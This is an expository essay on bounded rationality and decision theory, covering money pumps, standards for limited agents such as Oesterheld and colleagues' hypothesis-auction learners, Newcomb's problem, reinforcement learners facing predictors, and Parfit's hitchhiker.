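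| Exchange | While she can't compare A and C | After she decides that she prefers C to A |
|---|---|---|
| C for B | Pays $900 | Pays $900 |
| B for A | Pays $500 | Pays $500 |
| A for C | Refuses | Gets back $1,100 |
| Result | Owns car A, having paid $1,400 | Owns car C again and is $300 poorer |

She has become a money pump by meeting an extra axiom. If she had settled on A, she would have met both axioms and been safe, but she couldn't have known this by checking completeness alone.

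This doesn't refute Staffel's argument, which is about moving beliefs straight towards the nearest consistent ones. A person who becomes consistent by another route may well become less accurate. If the person with beliefs of 70 and 50 per cent changed them to 20 and 80, her beliefs would add up to 100, but her inaccuracy when it rains would rise from 0.34 to 1.28.

To move in the right direction, she has to know which consistent set of beliefs is nearest to her own. This is easy with two beliefs but may be intractable with hundreds. So the advice to approach the ideal, unlike Bales's distinction, depends on facts about people. It is good advice if people can find the right direction without much effort and if their remaining mistakes don't mean that moving closer leaves them worse off. The traders who stopped reversing their preferences after a few rounds met both conditions, but they could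 see from the market how much money their inconsistency was losing them.

### Standards that limited agents can meet

Other philosophers want to change the standard. Cherniak's *Minimal Rationality* (1986) requires only that an agent take some of the actions that suit her beliefs and desires and remove some of the inconsistencies in her beliefs. In *Realistic Decision Theory* (2004), Paul Weirich starts with utility maximization for ideal agents and looks for principles that still apply when the idealizations are dropped, for example when an agent has made earlier mistakes. Thorstad's *Inquiry Under Bounds* (2024) is mainly about how limited agents should inquire, including when it is rational to use a heuristic.

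One reason for changing the standard is that computing an answer takes time. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) points out that we can't expect estimates made with limited computation to follow the laws of probability, because following those laws takes computation. For example, someone who hasn't yet noticed that two statements are logically equivalent can give them different probabilities.

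Another reason applies even to an agent with unlimited computing power. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) describes a choice between two options. The first pays 0.5 for certain. The second pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option, and nothing otherwise. Suppose the agent knows everything that follows logically from its program, including what it will choose. If it knows it will take the first option, the second is worth 1, so it should take the second. If it knows it will take the second, the second is worth nothing, so it should take the first. No agent can both know what it will choose here and choose the better option. The example is artificial, but something similar can happen in a game between players who try to predict each other.

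Oesterheld and colleagues propose a standard for agents that learn from a long series of decisions. The agent considers many hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward. It has to meet two requirements:

1. In the long run, the agent's estimates of its own rewards must not be higher on average than the rewards it gets.
2. If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must keep testing it by following its advice. It can go on rejecting the hypothesis only if, in those tests, the rewards fall further and further behind the promises.

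Suppose an agent faces a long series of choices between a sure payment of 0.6 and a bet on a very remote binary digit of π, with a different digit each time. The bet pays 1 if the digit is 1 and nothing if it is 0. Following the hypothesis "Take the 0.6 and expect 0.6" always yields the predicted 0.6, so the agent can't reject it forever, and the agent's own estimates have to rise to at least 0.6. By the first requirement, it must then earn at least 0.6 on average. Since it can't predict the digits, betting on them would earn it only about 0.5, so it has to learn to take the sure payment nearly every time.

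A computer can meet this standard. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a program that auctions each decision among the hypotheses. The highest bidder chooses the option, pays the reward it promised and collects the actual reward. A hypothesis that promises too much runs out of money, but every hypothesis gets a small allowance so it can eventually bid again.

The usual objection to weaker standards is that they exclude too little. A person who made one sensible choice a year and corrected one contradiction might satisfy Cherniak's conditions as stated. Russell and Subramanian made a similar complaint about Simon's work on satisficing. They thought it was useful for describing real agents but did not provide a general framework for advising them.

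The learning standard has a similar weakness. The first requirement alone "does not constrain choice at all", because an agent could always bet on π and keep its average estimate low. Together, the two requirements constrain choices only in the long run, so an agent could choose badly a million times and still satisfy them if it improved later. Bounded optimality, which requires the best program a machine can run, excludes far more, but that program is usually hard to find. Oesterheld and colleagues accept the weaker standard because they think no theory could tell an agent how to make the best use of ten hours of computing on any problem it might face.

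The case for changing the standard depends on the premise that people can't do some calculations, but it doesn't require that they use simple rules or that selection favours those rules. Even if psychologists found that people calculate expected utilities whenever they can, these philosophers would still need an account of what people should do when they can't.

### Newcomb's problem

Theorists can also ask whether the agent has a good rule or disposition, rather than whether each choice was good. Utilitarians have done something similar. Adams (1976), in *Motive Utilitarianism*, applied the test of utility to motives, where others had applied it to acts or rules. Judging rules instead of acts often makes little difference, because good rules mostly lead to good acts, but it seems to matter a great deal in Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick introduced to philosophers in 1969.

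In the problem, as Isaacs and Levinstein set it out in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, someone can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has already guessed what she will do. The opaque box contains $1,000,000 if the predictor guessed that she would take only that box, and nothing if the predictor guessed that she would take both. Suppose the predictor is right 90 per cent of the time.

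Under causal decision theory, only what her choice can cause matters. The opaque box is already full or empty, and nothing she does now will change that.

| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The causal theorist takes both boxes, whatever the chance that the opaque box is full, because taking both gives her $1,000 more whether that box is full or empty.

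Evidential decision theory evaluates each choice by what an agent should expect to receive, given that she makes it. If she takes only the opaque box, that is strong evidence that the box is full.

| | Prediction right (0.9) | Prediction wrong (0.1) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $900,000 |
| Take both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 | $101,000 |

The evidential theorist takes one box, and would even if the predictor were right only 50.1 per cent of the time. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* explains that both theories maximize expected utility but divide the possibilities differently. Causal theory divides them into possibilities that the act doesn't cause, and evidential theory into possibilities whose probability is the same whichever act the agent chooses.

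Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* summarizes both sides of the debate over Newcomb's problem. The case for taking one box is that people who do so tend to leave rich, while people who take both tend to leave poor. Causal theorists reply that the predictor has chosen to reward people with irrational dispositions, and that once the boxes are in place, anyone who leaves the $1,000 behind has $1,000 less.

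Causal and evidential decision theory give the same answer in most decisions. For example, carrying an umbrella neither causes rain nor makes rain more likely on the evidence. Oesterheld (2019), in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, says the differences are probably inconsequential in most situations, though he rejects the view that the theories always agree. A walker could take her umbrella whenever the sky is grey, all her life, without anyone being able to tell which theory she followed. She may follow neither, because her rules may not cover a problem she has never met.

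### What a learner comes to do

A learner who meets the problem repeatedly does acquire an answer. Oesterheld (2018), in *Doing what has worked well in the past leads to evidential decision theory*, considers someone who follows what psychologists call the law of effect, which means she repeats actions that were followed by high rewards in similar situations. With the predictor above, taking one box will have paid her about $900,000 on average and taking both about $101,000, so she will take one box. She needs only a record of what each choice brought her, not a view about causes or evidence. Oesterheld calls the result trivial to prove but thinks it useful, because people are often surprised that evidential decision theory amounts to doing what has worked.

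The agents in Oesterheld and colleagues' theory also learn to take one box. On a scale where the largest prize is 1, a hypothesis that recommends taking both boxes and predicts a reward of 0.95 earns only about 0.1 when the agent tests it. It loses about 0.85 each time and soon has too little left to bid. These agents "generally side with" evidential theory in simple cases like this, although nobody designed them to maximize expected utility.

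These results depend on what the predictor can foresee. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies a predictor that knows how often an agent takes one box but not what it will do on a particular occasion. In this version, the opaque box contains 10 or nothing, and taking both boxes adds 5. If the agent takes one box 90 per cent of the time, the predictor fills the opaque box 90 per cent of the time, whichever choice the agent then makes.

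| How often the agent takes one box | Average when it takes one | Average when it takes both | Average overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | 14 | 9.5 |
| 50% | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 10% | 1 | 6 | 5.5 |
| Never | – | 5 | 5 |

At every stage, taking both boxes yields 5 more than taking one in the agent's own records, so the agent takes both more often. The predictor then fills the box less often, and the agent's average reward falls from nearly 10 to 5. Bell and colleagues proved that a learner of this type can settle on a policy only if every action the policy uses is the best available, given that policy. Here, a learner that never stops trying both actions can settle only on taking both boxes, but one that stops experimenting early enough can keep taking one box.

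The agent loses because it gives each action a value without accounting for how those values depend on its own habits. Bell and colleagues cite earlier work in which a learner that gives values to whole policies usually ends up with the policy that evidential theory favours. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) takes their result as a reason to develop methods that evaluate policies more directly.

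Self-driving cars face a milder version of the problem. Suppose engineers randomly set a car to drive carefully or aggressively each day. Other drivers wouldn't know which style the car was using, and careful driving would probably do better in the trial. Once careful cars became common, drivers would learn that these cars give way and would cut in front of them. People reportedly already bully cautious automated cars. The trial would measure the value of driving carefully on single days, not the value of being known to drive carefully.

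So simple learning rules don't always embody evidential decision theory. Whether they do depends on what the learner records and on how much other agents know about the learner.

### Parfit's hitchhiker

In a problem from the philosopher Derek Parfit, judging the disposition leads to an answer that neither causal nor evidential theory gives. A traveller is dying in the desert. A driver who is good at reading people will take her to town only if he expects her to pay him once they arrive. Once in town, she is safe, and paying him can't benefit her further.

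Suppose the rescue is worth 1,000 to her and the payment costs 10. The table compares two dispositions.

| Disposition | Driver judges correctly 90% of the time | Driver only guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Pays in town | 0.9 × 990 = 891 | 0.5 × 990 = 495 |
| Doesn't pay | 0.1 × 1,000 = 100 | 0.5 × 1,000 = 500 |

If the driver can predict whether the hitchhiker will pay, she is far better off being someone who pays. But once she is in town, she should keep the money according to causal decision theory. The same is true under evidential decision theory, because she already knows that the driver rescued her, so keeping the money is no longer evidence that he won't. Some theorists conclude that decision theory should be about choosing the best policy in advance.

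A traveller who learns only from what follows each act will learn not to pay, since paying always leaves her 10 poorer. Natural selection, by contrast, acts on whole lives, including those of travellers who died in the desert. *Morality as Parfitian-filtered Decision Theory?*, a forum post, suggests that many situations in human evolution had this structure, and that people who felt they should pay, even without expecting any benefit, were more likely to survive. It also gives the example of parents who gained nothing for themselves by caring for their children but still passed on the disposition to care.

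The first commenter on the post objected that selection could have achieved the same result by changing what people want. If a traveller dislikes breaking promises more than she dislikes losing 10, then paying maximizes her utility and standard theory needs no revision. According to the post, such explanations also fit the behaviour but are less economical because they add a new desire.

In the post's version of the story, the traveller makes no promise, so a dislike of breaking promises wouldn't make her pay. The commenter could add a dislike of ingratitude. But as with Sen's polite dinner guest, a theorist who can add a desire whenever a choice seems to violate the axioms can make any behaviour fit them.

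Defenders of standard theory can also reply that the fault lies in the traveller's situation. If she could sign an enforceable contract in the desert, signing it would be rational under both causal and evidential theory. In 2004, Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne argued that when a decision rule leads to disaster only for agents who can't bind themselves in this way, the disaster doesn't count against the rule. In *Binding and Its Consequences* (2010), Meacham finds that this principle has surprising implications for other debates in decision theory and recommends rejecting it.

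A local rule can bind someone as a contract would. Suppose a traveller stranded in the desert promises to pay a driver once he takes her to town. If she recalculates in town, she will keep the money, and a driver who can predict this will leave her in the desert. A habit of paying her debts, without working out what each payment will gain her, would commit her to paying. In this case the habit is better than the calculation, even if calculating takes no effort.

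The philosophical claim that we should judge dispositions doesn't depend on whether anyone evolved to have them, and the arithmetic in the table holds for an invented traveller as well as a real one. But the claim that selection gave people such a habit needs evidence that our ancestors often depended on others who could tell who would pay, because the habit loses its advantage when the driver can only guess.
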